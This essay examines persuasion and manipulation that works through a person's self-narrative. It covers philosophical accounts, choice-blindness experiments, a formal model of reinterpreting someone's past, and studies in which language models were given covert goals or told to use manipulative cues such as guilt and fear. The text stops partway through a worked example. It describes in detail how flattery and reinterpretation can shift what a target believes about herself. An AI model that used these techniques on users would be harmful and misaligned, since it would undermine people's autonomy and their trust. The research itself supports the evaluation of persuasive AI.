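# Persuasion and manipulation through a person's self-narrative: formal models, evidence and AI

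## Persuasion through a person's story about themselves

Persuasion through a self-narrative is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by influencing their account of who they are. A charity does this when it addresses past donors as people who never look away, and a friend does it when he talks a man out of a quarrel by reminding him that he has never held grudges. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied parts of the subject. AI researchers have joined them more recently, since people now reveal such accounts in personal conversations with chatbots.

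People can leave out or misdescribe their own motives in the stories they tell about themselves. An influencer (a person or system trying to change a target's belief or choice) who understands both the target's story and the motives behind it might therefore steer the target with messages that feel like the target's own reasoning. A formal model might predict the effect of such influence, and a formal definition might separate it from honest persuasion. The demands that developers and regulators can reasonably make of persuasive AI systems depend on how well such models and definitions work.

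### Self-narratives and hidden motives

A self-narrative is the account a person gives, to themselves and to others, of who they are and why they act. "I left the bank because I can't work for people who want me to nod" could be part of one. Psychologists study the full version as narrative identity. In *Narrative Identity*, McAdams and McLean define it as an internalized and evolving life story that joins a reconstructed past to an imagined future and gives life some unity and purpose.

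People can make mistakes when they reconstruct their past as a story. In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, the philosopher Schechtman agrees with critics that people select, interpret and rearrange events in these stories. Many people remember the past in ways that flatter them, while others see everything from the role of victim or loser. Schechtman still holds that self-narratives help make people moral agents, provided nobody concludes that a person simply is whoever they claim to be.

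A self-narrative also bears on future choices. *Living as Storytelling* (2006), a blog essay, summarises the philosopher David Velleman's view that someone who acts intentionally first judges that an action would fit their story, and then acts to bring their life into line with it. Subconscious desires can also produce behaviour, but the person doesn't understand it at the time and has to piece together an explanation afterwards. If Velleman is even roughly right, an influencer may be able to change what a target does without changing what the target wants, by changing which action looks like the natural next step in the story.

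A hidden motive is a cause of a person's choices that their self-narrative leaves out or denies. In *Mysterious Motivation*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people think they choose medical treatments mainly for health, but use medicine more to show concern for others and to let others show concern for them. He adds that sales staff pay close attention to things that buyers would deny caring about. This suggests, but does not prove, that buyers often misjudge their own motives, since sales staff can be wrong about buyers too.

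The psychologist Kihlstrom notes that "unconscious motivation" in its modern sense covers ordinary needs, desires and goals, so this account does not depend on Freud. A person's stated reason can be true even when they have a hidden motive. The philosopher Sandis (2015) argues that people often correctly identify the considerations they acted on but are largely unaware of why those considerations count as reasons for them. For example, a man who says he bought a car for its safety record may be right about that but have no idea why safety matters so much to him.

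### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

This section uses "persuasion" as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) does, for any attempt to change a belief or choice by communication. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, but excludes threats of violence, which count as coercion. Some writers use the word more narrowly, for argument only, and others use it more broadly, to include force and threats.

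Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject. For example, a doctor might show a patient the trial results for a drug and answer her questions about them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) emphasizes that the argument must be transparent and that anyone must be able to question it. Rational persuasion can still lead to a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by sound reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

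Manipulation is persuasion that works by misusing or getting round the target's judgement. The philosopher Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father who thinks his daughter should save her money instead of going to Brazil. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. His real objection is the cost, but he never argues that point. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a typical description of manipulation as often covert and as using emotional or cognitive weak points to avoid scrutiny. But the daughter in Barnhill's example may fully understand what her father is doing, and accounts differ on what manipulation requires.

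The two kinds also occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body. Classifying the coach's influence requires deciding whether to judge the whole session, each sentence or the coach's intention.

### Mara and the adviser

Mara is an invented investor who thinks of herself as an independent-minded judge of investments. She reads company accounts herself and likes to tell friends about the fashionable shares she refused to buy. She also wants recognition, more than she would admit, and she is very pleased when people she respects notice her sound judgement. This motive conflicts a little with her story about herself, since a person who did not care what others thought would have less use for their admiration. She is now considering a fund, and the adviser she is meeting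 earns a commission if she buys it.

The adviser could give Mara evidence, such as the fund's fees, its returns over ten years, its worst losses, and how a cheap index fund did over the same period. She can check all of this and decline to invest. Even this, which looks like the plainest case of rational persuasion, can mislead her because the adviser picks the figures. He could show only the years in which the fund beat the market, and every number would still be true. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) raises the general worry that selecting information might itself be manipulative, even when the influence is purely informational.

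The adviser could lie and tell her that the fund has never had a losing year when it has had two. She would then reason normally from a false premise. This is his most obviously dishonest option, and people can condemn it without agreeing on whether it is manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation. Barnhill does not think that simply lying to someone is manipulation, but reports that the philosopher Robert Noggle thinks it is.

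Or he could say that the fund suits people who think for themselves. This tells Mara almost nothing about the fund, but it makes buying seem like something a person like her would do. It also gives her some of the recognition she wants, from a professional, for the quality she most wants noticed. Because the compliment praises her for not needing approval, she can enjoy the approval without admitting that she wanted it. If someone later asked why she bought, she would sincerely say that she had made up her own mind.

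*Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008) discusses the scene in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* where the conspirator Decius explains how to handle Caesar. When Decius tells Caesar that he is a man who hates flatterers, Caesar agrees, "being then most flattered". According to Palomar College's logic-teaching page *Appeal to Flattery*, advice to "go your own way" can also flatter, by implying that the listener is special. Eylon and Heyd point out that such flattery takes knowledge of the target's vanity and ambition. A true compliment can still be flattery if the speaker would have said it whether or not it was true, to get what he wanted.

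Barnhill describes two fictional cases about real politicians that are similar to Mara's. In both, President Bush is unsure about several policies, including the invasion of Iraq. In one version, Vice President Cheney tells him that he is the kind of man who makes the tough decisions others lack the courage for. In the other, his adviser Karl Rove tells him that making decisions that look tough will help him get re-elected. Bush goes ahead both times, and neither man has said whether the policies are any good. Barnhill judges that only Cheney manipulates Bush.

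By that pattern, the adviser's line about people who think for themselves is manipulation. It might not be if the fund bought unpopular companies and its clients tended to sell in a panic whenever newspapers criticized it. An investor who ignores the crowd would then do better in the fund than most. The adviser's sentence would flatter Mara as much as before, but it would also give her a reason to invest that she could check.

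Finally, the adviser could remark that Mara seems to want credit for spotting this fund, and ask whether that is affecting her view of it. This could help her see her wish for recognition and discount it, and she may well decide to wait a week. That is hard to object to, but he could be mistaken about her, and he still earns his commission if she buys. He could also add that few clients are honest enough to face such a thing about themselves, which would put Mara in the same position Decius put Caesar in. If the insight wins her trust, she might be even more likely to buy the fund than if he had complimented her.

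Philosophers disagree about which of these cases are manipulation. Their rival accounts are based on whether the adviser's words are true, what his aim is, how much Mara knows of that aim, or what happens to her reasoning, and these criteria classify the cases differently.

A human adviser sees Mara perhaps twice a year and has other clients to think about. An AI system can talk with her privately for hours and, months later, use what she told it. Its developer can also train it on how people respond, which makes phrasings that please or persuade more common, whether or not anyone planned that. El-Sayed and colleagues add that such a system can adjust to a person's replies in real time and persuade over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and that there are too many of these conversations for people to review. People supply much of the information the system needs themselves. Kellogg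 Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* describes chatbot conversations as a possible new source of personal information for tailoring, which means fitting a message to known or inferred facts about the target. If Mara has spent a year telling an assistant about her best and worst investments, the assistant has a good part of her self-narrative in her own words.

### What it would mean to formalise this

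Here, "formalise" can mean building a model that predicts a message's effect, writing a definition that distinguishes manipulation from honest influence, or designing a test to run on a real system.

A predictive model estimates how much a message will change a particular person's belief or choice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in some conditions had hidden instructions to steer the conversation, and rated the belief again. Four language models read the transcripts and the starting ratings and predicted the final ones. They showed real but modest skill. The changes they predicted correlated with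 the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect, and the typical error was 20 points or more. Giving the models a profile of the person, including personality scores, made no consistent difference. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A definition of manipulation is meant to settle whether a given episode of influence is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the identification question and separates it from the question of when manipulation is wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of that person's decision-making. To apply this definition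 to Mara's case, somebody still has to decide whether a wish for recognition is a bias, and whether a decision that she would defend with good arguments has been degraded.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their finance experiment closely resembles Mara's situation. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, talked with a model instructed to favour one fund, and divided the sum again. They could then stake a bonus on the result. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking with the model. The researchers ran similar experiments on health supplements and public policy.

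Doing one of these jobs well does not mean doing the others well. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations with four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and almost none of the scores correlated with how much people's beliefs had changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. The detectors may still work well for their intended purpose, since a conversation can be full of manipulative language without changing anyone's beliefs.

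Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap. In one version of their experiments, they told the model to use manipulative cues; in another, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, where 30.3 per cent of responses contained at least one under the first instruction and 8.8 per cent under the second. Yet how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them did not differ significantly between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, though the researchers did not correct this result for the number of comparisons they made.

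In Mara's case, a perfect predictive model might find that an honest table of fees and the compliment each raise her chance of buying by twenty points, but it would not show that anyone might object to one of them. A definition that classed the compliment as manipulation would not establish whether it had any effect. The cue count could also miss the compliment, because flattery is not among the eight cues Akbulut and colleagues looked for: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, sowing doubt about the target's surroundings, sowing doubt about the target's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Only their measure of changed beliefs and choices would detect the effect of the adviser's compliment. They call this measure persuasive efficacy because it also counts people moved by good arguments.

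## How far people's accounts of themselves miss what moves them

The adviser's compliment works on Mara as described only if she leaves her wish for recognition out of her account of why she buys. Psychologists have studied such omissions since the 1970s, mostly in experiments where they influence people's behavior and then ask them to explain it. They disagree about how common the omissions are, and the rate depends largely on the kind of choice people have to explain.

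### Reported reasons and measured causes

The best-known of these studies appears in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Interviewers who said they were running a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another of the paper's small experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs raised the rate of intended answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

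Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking inward. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. They varied five details, including the applicant's looks, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected each rating. The correlation between their reports and the true effects was 0.94 for intelligence, but ranged from -0.31 to 0.14 for liking, sympathy and flexibility. Other women, who never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate on all four. If that result held generally, an influencer who knew what Mara's friends accept as a good reason could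 predict most of what she will say about her purchase.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. They also thought that people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as when a man dislikes a stranger for hitting him.

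Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that position itself caused the stocking choices. Shoppers may have worked from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever it seemed as good as the one before, a habit that Nisbett and Wilson had also considered. Those shoppers would then have ended up with the rightmost pair by following a rule about quality. A commentary published with the review adds that when the stockings are identical, there is no good reason for people to find, so any reason they give must be wrong. It compares this to testing colour vision in poor light. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the causes of a mental process are not the process itself, so a shopper could accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing what had biased the comparison.

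Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. They also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own reasoning. The design had obscured this because each woman read only one version of the file and so could not know how she would have rated the applicant without the spilled coffee. Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the results do not hold up when checked for demand effects, the tendency of participants to respond according to what they think the experimenter wants.

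Newer experiments gave people a better chance of describing their own choices accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, each described in a table of nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they estimated from the choices. The average correlation for an individual was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

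The participants also described their own weights more accurately than outside observers did, even though the observers saw all of a participant's choices and were paid more for greater accuracy. This counts against the idea that people know themselves only as a well-informed stranger would. But participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the method that best fitted their choices.

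These conditions favoured self-knowledge. The table listed every attribute, the experimenters told people beforehand to notice how they were choosing, and the choices gave people little to be ashamed of. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they can have a motive to remain ignorant of their biases. Mara could probably say quite accurately how much she cares about a fund's fees and past returns. She might be less accurate about how much she cares what her friends will think, because a table of funds wouldn't list that.

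### Switched answers

In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has switched their recorded choice or answer, and they often give reasons for the replacement. Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handing them the photograph they had rejected. Many participants explained why they had preferred that face. Experiments on moral and political opinions are more relevant to self-narrative, since people often describe themselves by what they believe.

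For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed new wording that reversed two of the statements. The ratings did not change, so a person who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should. The experimenter then asked participants to read three answers aloud, including the two reversed ones, and to explain them.

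Participants caught 47 per cent of the reversals, including those they mentioned noticing only when the researchers questioned them afterwards. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one. They caught more when their opinions were strong, but still missed nearly a third of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Three raters who did not know the original answers read what people had said and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

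During the 2010 Swedish general election, the Lund University team asked people to mark their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left and right coalitions and to rate 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). With 113 of them, the experimenter watched them answer, secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side, and stuck it over the first. This changed about seven answers per person. People had to explain about four of the changed answers and corrected 22 per cent of those, nearly always blaming their own misreading or a slip of the pen. The experimenter then added up the sheet with them, and 92 per cent accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

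Finally, they marked their voting intention again. It had moved 15.9 millimetres on average towards the altered total, compared with 1.7 in a group whose answers the experimenter had left alone. The paper describes 48 per cent as open to changing coalition, but only 10 per cent crossed from one side to the other. Another 19 per cent went from supporting a side to being undecided, and 6 per cent went the other way. The remaining 12 per cent were undecided both before and after, so their category had not changed. The researchers measured what people said minutes later, not how they voted.

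About half of the people who resisted the altered total pointed to their ideological identity or to how they had voted before. They treated a story about who they were as a reason to discount the evidence on the sheet. A self-narrative can apparently protect a person from influence as well as expose them to it.

In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues used the method to make people look moderate. Around the first presidential debate of 2016, 122 people in New York compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and diplomacy. For 69 of these people, the experimenters moved most answers towards the middle, then showed them a score describing them as mainly "open-minded". These participants corrected only 12 per cent of the changes they discussed, and 94 per cent of them justified the score. One who had favoured Clinton said, "I'd like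 to think I'm a little moderate." In an online version with 498 people, participants corrected 41 per cent of the changes, perhaps because a website is more likely than a paper form to lose answers. Supporters of the two candidates were equally likely to accept and justify the changes.

Yet the false score didn't change how people rated the candidates overall in either version, and Clinton's and Trump's supporters still preferred their own candidate. Strandberg and colleagues also suspect that the label mattered, and that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". "Open-minded" is a compliment, much like the adviser's line about people who think for themselves, and part of its appeal may come from self-image utility, the value of believing that one is a certain kind of person.

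Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Three trained magicians switched answers for 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires. People missed 60 per cent of the switches in answers they had to explain, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their mind. At the Swedish rate, five or six would have switched sides. Some said their feelings about the other party were too strong for them to switch, and others said the questions had missed what their politics was about. In an online version completed by 3,106 people, 5 per cent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The online test is a weaker comparison with Sweden because people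 were told that a supposed algorithm had placed them closer to the other candidate, and they had no sum to check.

The Argentine team also asked the online participants how confident they were in each answer. Among answers of similar strength, average confidence was 74 out of 100 for switched answers that people let stand and 80 for unswitched answers. Rieznik and colleagues read this as a sign that people unconsciously detected the switches. Another possibility is that people felt something was off but didn't object.

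Other work supports that second reading. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10 per cent of adolescents objected to a switch at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed it, though some may have been saving face. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which measured people's pupils as well as their behaviour, concludes that many participants are not really blind to the switch, and distinguishes detecting it from reporting it. Someone who spots a switch and politely plays along has not changed their view of themselves, so the raw figures for missed switches probably overstate how much people's accounts of themselves change.

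Still, politeness can't easily explain why Swedes changed their voting intentions after the trick, or why political attitudes in an earlier experiment, which Strandberg and colleagues cite, shifted towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The more defensible conclusion is that particular opinions change fairly easily, while commitments such as a vote sometimes change but often don't.

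The participants in these experiments reasoned from a forged record. If they trusted the sheet, they had to conclude either that they held the views on it or that they had made several large mistakes, and the first was the more sensible guess. Mara's adviser has no such record to forge, so he can only suggest a description of her and hope that she recognizes herself.

### Motives in questionnaires and motives in stories

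Switching people's answers shows that they can defend a view they did not state, but it does not identify motives they failed to mention. To find those, psychologists need a measure that does not rely on what people say about themselves. McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued in a 1989 review that such a measure existed and that it picked up something different from questionnaires. They called the motives people report "self-attributed" motives. Implicit motives are those that researchers measure from the themes of what people write or say.

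People are usually shown a handful of ambiguous pictures, such as two women working in a laboratory. They spend about five minutes on each, writing a story about what is happening, what led up to it, what the characters want and how it will end. Trained coders then compare the sentences with a manual, which software can now partly do. A character who wants to do something better than anyone else counts towards achievement, one who wants to mend a friendship towards affiliation, and one who wants to impress or control others towards power. The coders add up these themes and adjust for the length of the stories. Researchers originally found the themes by arousing a motive in one group, for example by telling students that a test measured their ability, and looking for what appeared more often in their stories than in a neutral group's.

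McClelland and his co-authors held that implicit motives predict what people do of their own accord over long periods, and that self-attributed motives predict what they choose when others have made the expected response clear. In a study of managers at the telephone company AT&T, McClelland and Boyatzis found that those in non-technical jobs whose stories had strong power themes, few affiliation themes and signs of self-restraint tended to have risen further 8 and 16 years later. For self-attributed motives, the 1989 review cites an experiment in which students who described themselves as keen to achieve gave more weight to an expert's opinion of a painting.

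Mara's wish for recognition would fall under power, which in these manuals includes concern for one's reputation. If the theory is right, she could fill her stories with people making an impression and still say on a questionnaire that she doesn't care about applause. The stories would better predict how often, over the years, she turns the conversation to her investments, while the questionnaire would better predict whether she tells the adviser that she wants to decide alone.

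The two kinds of measure are only weakly correlated. Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.09 for achievement, and Köllner and Schultheiss's 2014 meta-analysis found an average of about 0.13 across achievement, affiliation and power. At a correlation of 0.13, one measure accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

Critics explain this by arguing that the stories measure very little. Entwisle argued in 1972 that a person's achievement scores differ so much from picture to picture that their reliability seldom exceeds 0.3 or 0.4, where 1 is perfect. Atkinson answered that a motive can weaken for a while after a person expresses it, as hunger does after a meal, so scores could vary between stories even if the total was stable. Winter and Stewart later showed that scores become more consistent when researchers tell people writing stories a second time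 that they may repeat themselves, because people often assume they should invent something new.

Unreliable measures lower a correlation, and the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the stories had a reliability of 0.3 and the questionnaire one of 0.8, the multiplier would be about 0.49, and an observed correlation of 0.13 would imply a true one of about 0.27. This is still low, so noise alone probably does not explain the gap. But the noise does make the stories a risky basis for judging any one person. An influencer who read a power motive into five stories by Mara could easily be wrong about her, even if such scores predict something about managers on average.

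### People who do not live by a story

McAdams studies self-narratives by asking people to divide their lives into chapters and describe a high point, a low point and a turning point. Coders then look for patterns such as redemption, in which something bad leads to something good. Schechtman goes further, arguing in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that having a self-narrative is part of what makes someone a person in the full sense. The person must be able to explain parts of the narrative when asked, and it must broadly fit the facts, but it need not be a finished autobiography.

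In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the psychological claim that people ordinarily experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they ought to. He writes that some people feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future. Others, whom he calls Episodic, mostly don't feel this, and he counts himself among them. Episodic people remember their past but don't feel that their present self lived through it. Strawson thinks that some of them live very good lives. He also warns that the claim that everyone lives by narratives becomes trivial if even making coffee counts as a narrative because its steps have to come in order.

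If Strawson is right, an appeal such as "you have never been someone who follows the crowd" should influence some people less, because they take little interest in whether today's choice fits the rest of their lives. It is not known how many people are like this. Strawson argues from his own experience and from writers he considers similar, and offers no survey.

His objection is also narrower than it may seem. The New Yorkers needed only a flattering trait, and a sheet of paper that seemed to confirm it, to defend their open-mindedness. The adviser's compliment doesn't depend on Mara having a life story either. She could be as Episodic as Strawson and still like to think she has a mind of her own. So the number of people who live by a long story about themselves probably limits influence that works through their past much more than influence that works through a description of what they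 are like now.

### Whether a true motive lies behind the account

The evidence suggests that people partly construct their accounts of themselves when they need them, and that other people can sometimes change those accounts. It does not show that each account hides a true motive that a clever enough observer could uncover. In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues point out that people often defended the second answer just as convincingly as the first, which makes it hard to call the first their real view and the second a mistake. If a view counted as real only when its holder would notice a reversal, about half of the participants' opinions on the most prominent moral issues of the day would not count. The researchers did not want to accept that conclusion, or to dismiss ordinary attitude surveys as meaningless. Some opinions may be less settled than people's ratings on a scale make them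 seem.

The same goes for motives. Mara may have wanted recognition steadily since childhood. She may want it only around people who seem to know about money, in which case the adviser's manner helped create the want that his compliment satisfied. Or she may have several weak wants, none of which is the real reason. We can't tell from her purchase alone which of these is true.

This matters most for the adviser's remark that she seems to want credit for spotting the fund. If she agrees, he can't tell from that whether he has uncovered a hidden motive or given her a new account of herself, which she accepts and explains as readily as the New Yorkers explained their open-mindedness.

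## Persuasion by reinterpreting a person's past

The adviser can give Mara a new account of herself without telling her any new facts. She knows her own trades better than he does, and he only changes what she thinks they show. Economists have a formal model of this kind of influence. An earlier theory implied that such influence is impossible, while this model allows it but limits how far an influencer can move a belief.

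### Choosing the evidence

The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the earlier theory, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30 per cent after a perfect one.

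The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing a less accurate investigation, although he must report the result honestly. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and his best design incriminates all of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, calculates that an incriminated defendant has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and convicts all 60.

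The judge reasons correctly. She puts the probability of guilt at 50 per cent for the 60 incriminated defendants and zero for the other 40, which averages to the 30 per cent she started with. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, this average always equals the starting probability. The prosecutor can therefore choose how her beliefs spread out around 30 per cent, but he can't change the average.

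This leaves no room for framing, because the judge already knows how often each result occurs for guilty and for innocent defendants. A closing speech that added no evidence would have no effect on her. Mara is in a different position, because nobody has told her how often good and bad judges of investments sell at the right moment.

### Choosing what the evidence means

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) model an influencer who can't change the evidence but can offer a target an interpretation of events they have both seen. An interpretation is a claim about how likely those events were under each possible state of the world. The target compares the influencer's interpretation with the one she already holds and adopts the one that fits better, meaning the one that makes the events more probable given her prior beliefs. If the two fit equally well, she adopts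 the influencer's. She then updates by Bayes' rule as if the interpretation she adopted were true.

For example, an investor is considering the sixth company of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. She starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely and that the entrepreneur's rate has never changed, so she gives the sixth company a 57 per cent chance. Someone who wants her money suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises her estimate to 80 per cent. The new interpretation also fits the record better, because two failures followed by three successes had a probability of 8.3 per cent under it and only 1.7 per cent under the old one. The investor adopts the new interpretation, even though the old one is true.

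The limit on belief change follows from Bayes' rule. Under any interpretation, the target's new belief in a state is:

posterior = prior × (probability of the events in that state) ÷ (fit of the interpretation)

A probability can't be more than 1, so the posterior can't be more than the prior divided by the fit. The target adopts the new interpretation only if it fits at least as well as her old one. Therefore:

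posterior ≤ prior ÷ (fit of the interpretation already held)

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove the converse, that if the target is willing to consider every interpretation, the influencer can lead her to any set of beliefs that stays within this limit for every state.

The limit exists because people learn little from events they expected. To change a belief a lot, an interpretation has to make the events strong evidence for something the target thought unlikely, and under that interpretation the target would have expected such events to be improbable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that nobody could use a single successful free throw to persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James. Free throws are common and players like James are very rare, so the claim fits what the fan knows much worse than the ordinary explanation does.

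They give a similar example about a fund. Pat thinks that 20 per cent of actively managed funds are good, and this one had high returns last year. He believes that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones have such years, so his interpretation has a fit of 0.35 and he puts the chance that the fund is good at 43 per cent. He will invest if that chance reaches 50 per cent. If a broker tells him that only good funds have high returns, he rejects this because its fit is 0.20, lower than that of his own interpretation. If she says that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them slightly less than a fifth of the time, he accepts this, raises his estimate to 57 per cent and invests. But if Pat had initially thought that only 10 per cent of funds were good, no interpretation of last year's returns could have persuaded him to invest.

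### How far Mara's opinion of herself can move

Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply their model to finance, law and business. The rest of Mara's example extends it to a person's beliefs about herself.

Mara once sold some shares shortly before they fell. Her prior probability of being a good judge of investments is 0.5. She remembers needing a deposit for a flat that spring, and thinks there was a 0.8 chance that she would have sold then, whether or not she had good judgement. This interpretation has a fit of 0.8 and leaves her belief at 0.5, because it makes the sale equally likely either way.

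By the formula, the adviser can raise her belief to at most 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. He could do this by suggesting that someone with real judgement would certainly have sold, while someone without it would have sold with probability 0.6. The fit of his story is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as that of her own story about the deposit, so she accepts his. If he went further and said that only someone with real judgement would have sold, the fit would drop to 0.5, and she would find her own story more convincing and keep it.

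Now suppose there was no flat. Mara can't remember why she sold, puts it down to chance, and gives the sale a probability of 0.4 whether or not she is a good judge. The adviser's bolder claim, with its fit of 0.5, now fits the sale better than her own interpretation. If she adopts it, she becomes certain that she is a good judge. The formula gives a limit of 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, which no longer restricts the adviser because no probability can be higher than 1.

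In this model, people are easiest to persuade about the parts of their past they can't explain. A long past also makes them easier to persuade. If Mara has made two sales like the one that paid for the flat, and treats them as independent, her interpretation of both together has a fit of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the ceiling on her belief rises from 0.625 to 0.78. With three sales the ceiling is 0.98, and with four there is none. This assumes that she would consider an interpretation in which a good judge was bound to make exactly those sales. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove more generally that additional evidence gives the influencer more freedom if it is open to interpretation and less if it has only one possible reading. For example, a statement comparing Mara's returns over twenty years with an index fund's would be much harder to reinterpret than twenty years of memories.

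These calculations depend on how someone describes the past. "I sold that spring" describes a fairly likely event. "I sold nine days before the fall" describes a much less likely one, so using it lowers the fit of Mara's own interpretation and raises the ceiling. The model does not determine which description she will use, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that anyone applying it has to judge what counts as the evidence. A company's results usually have a natural description, but a person can describe a memory in many ways. The figure of 0.625 therefore illustrates how the ceiling works, but nobody could measure it in a real person.

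The model also implies that a friend can sometimes protect Mara better with a false interpretation than with the true one. Suppose that the sale really was luck, and a friend tells her so. Luck explains a well-timed sale rather poorly, with a fit of 0.4, so the adviser can easily offer an interpretation that fits better. The friend would protect her better by insisting that she was bound to sell that spring, even if this was false. That interpretation has a fit of 1, the maximum, and leaves her at 0.5, as the truth would have.

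Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate the difference for the entrepreneur with two failures and three successes. A persuader facing someone who only states the truth can raise the investor's estimate for the sixth company to 99 per cent, if she will consider any interpretation. He can raise it only to 76 per cent against someone who wants her to reach the correct estimate but will exaggerate how well the evidence fits it.

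If two influencers want to move the target in opposite directions, and she is open to every interpretation, she keeps her original beliefs. Each can counter the other's interpretation with one that fits the events better, until one of them offers an interpretation that makes the events inevitable, so she learns nothing from them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to a jury that hears closing arguments from both sides and reaches the same verdict as it would have without the disputed evidence. By contrast, when opposing lawyers compete by choosing which evidence to gather, as in Bayesian persuasion, the jurors see all the evidence.

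### Private messages

An influencer does better in this model if he can speak to people separately. Schwartzstein and Sunderam add a second investor, Oscar, to the example of Pat and the fund. Oscar thinks that 40 per cent of funds are good and that high returns are no evidence of quality, since 64 per cent of good and bad funds alike have them. Like Pat, he will invest if he thinks the fund has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good.

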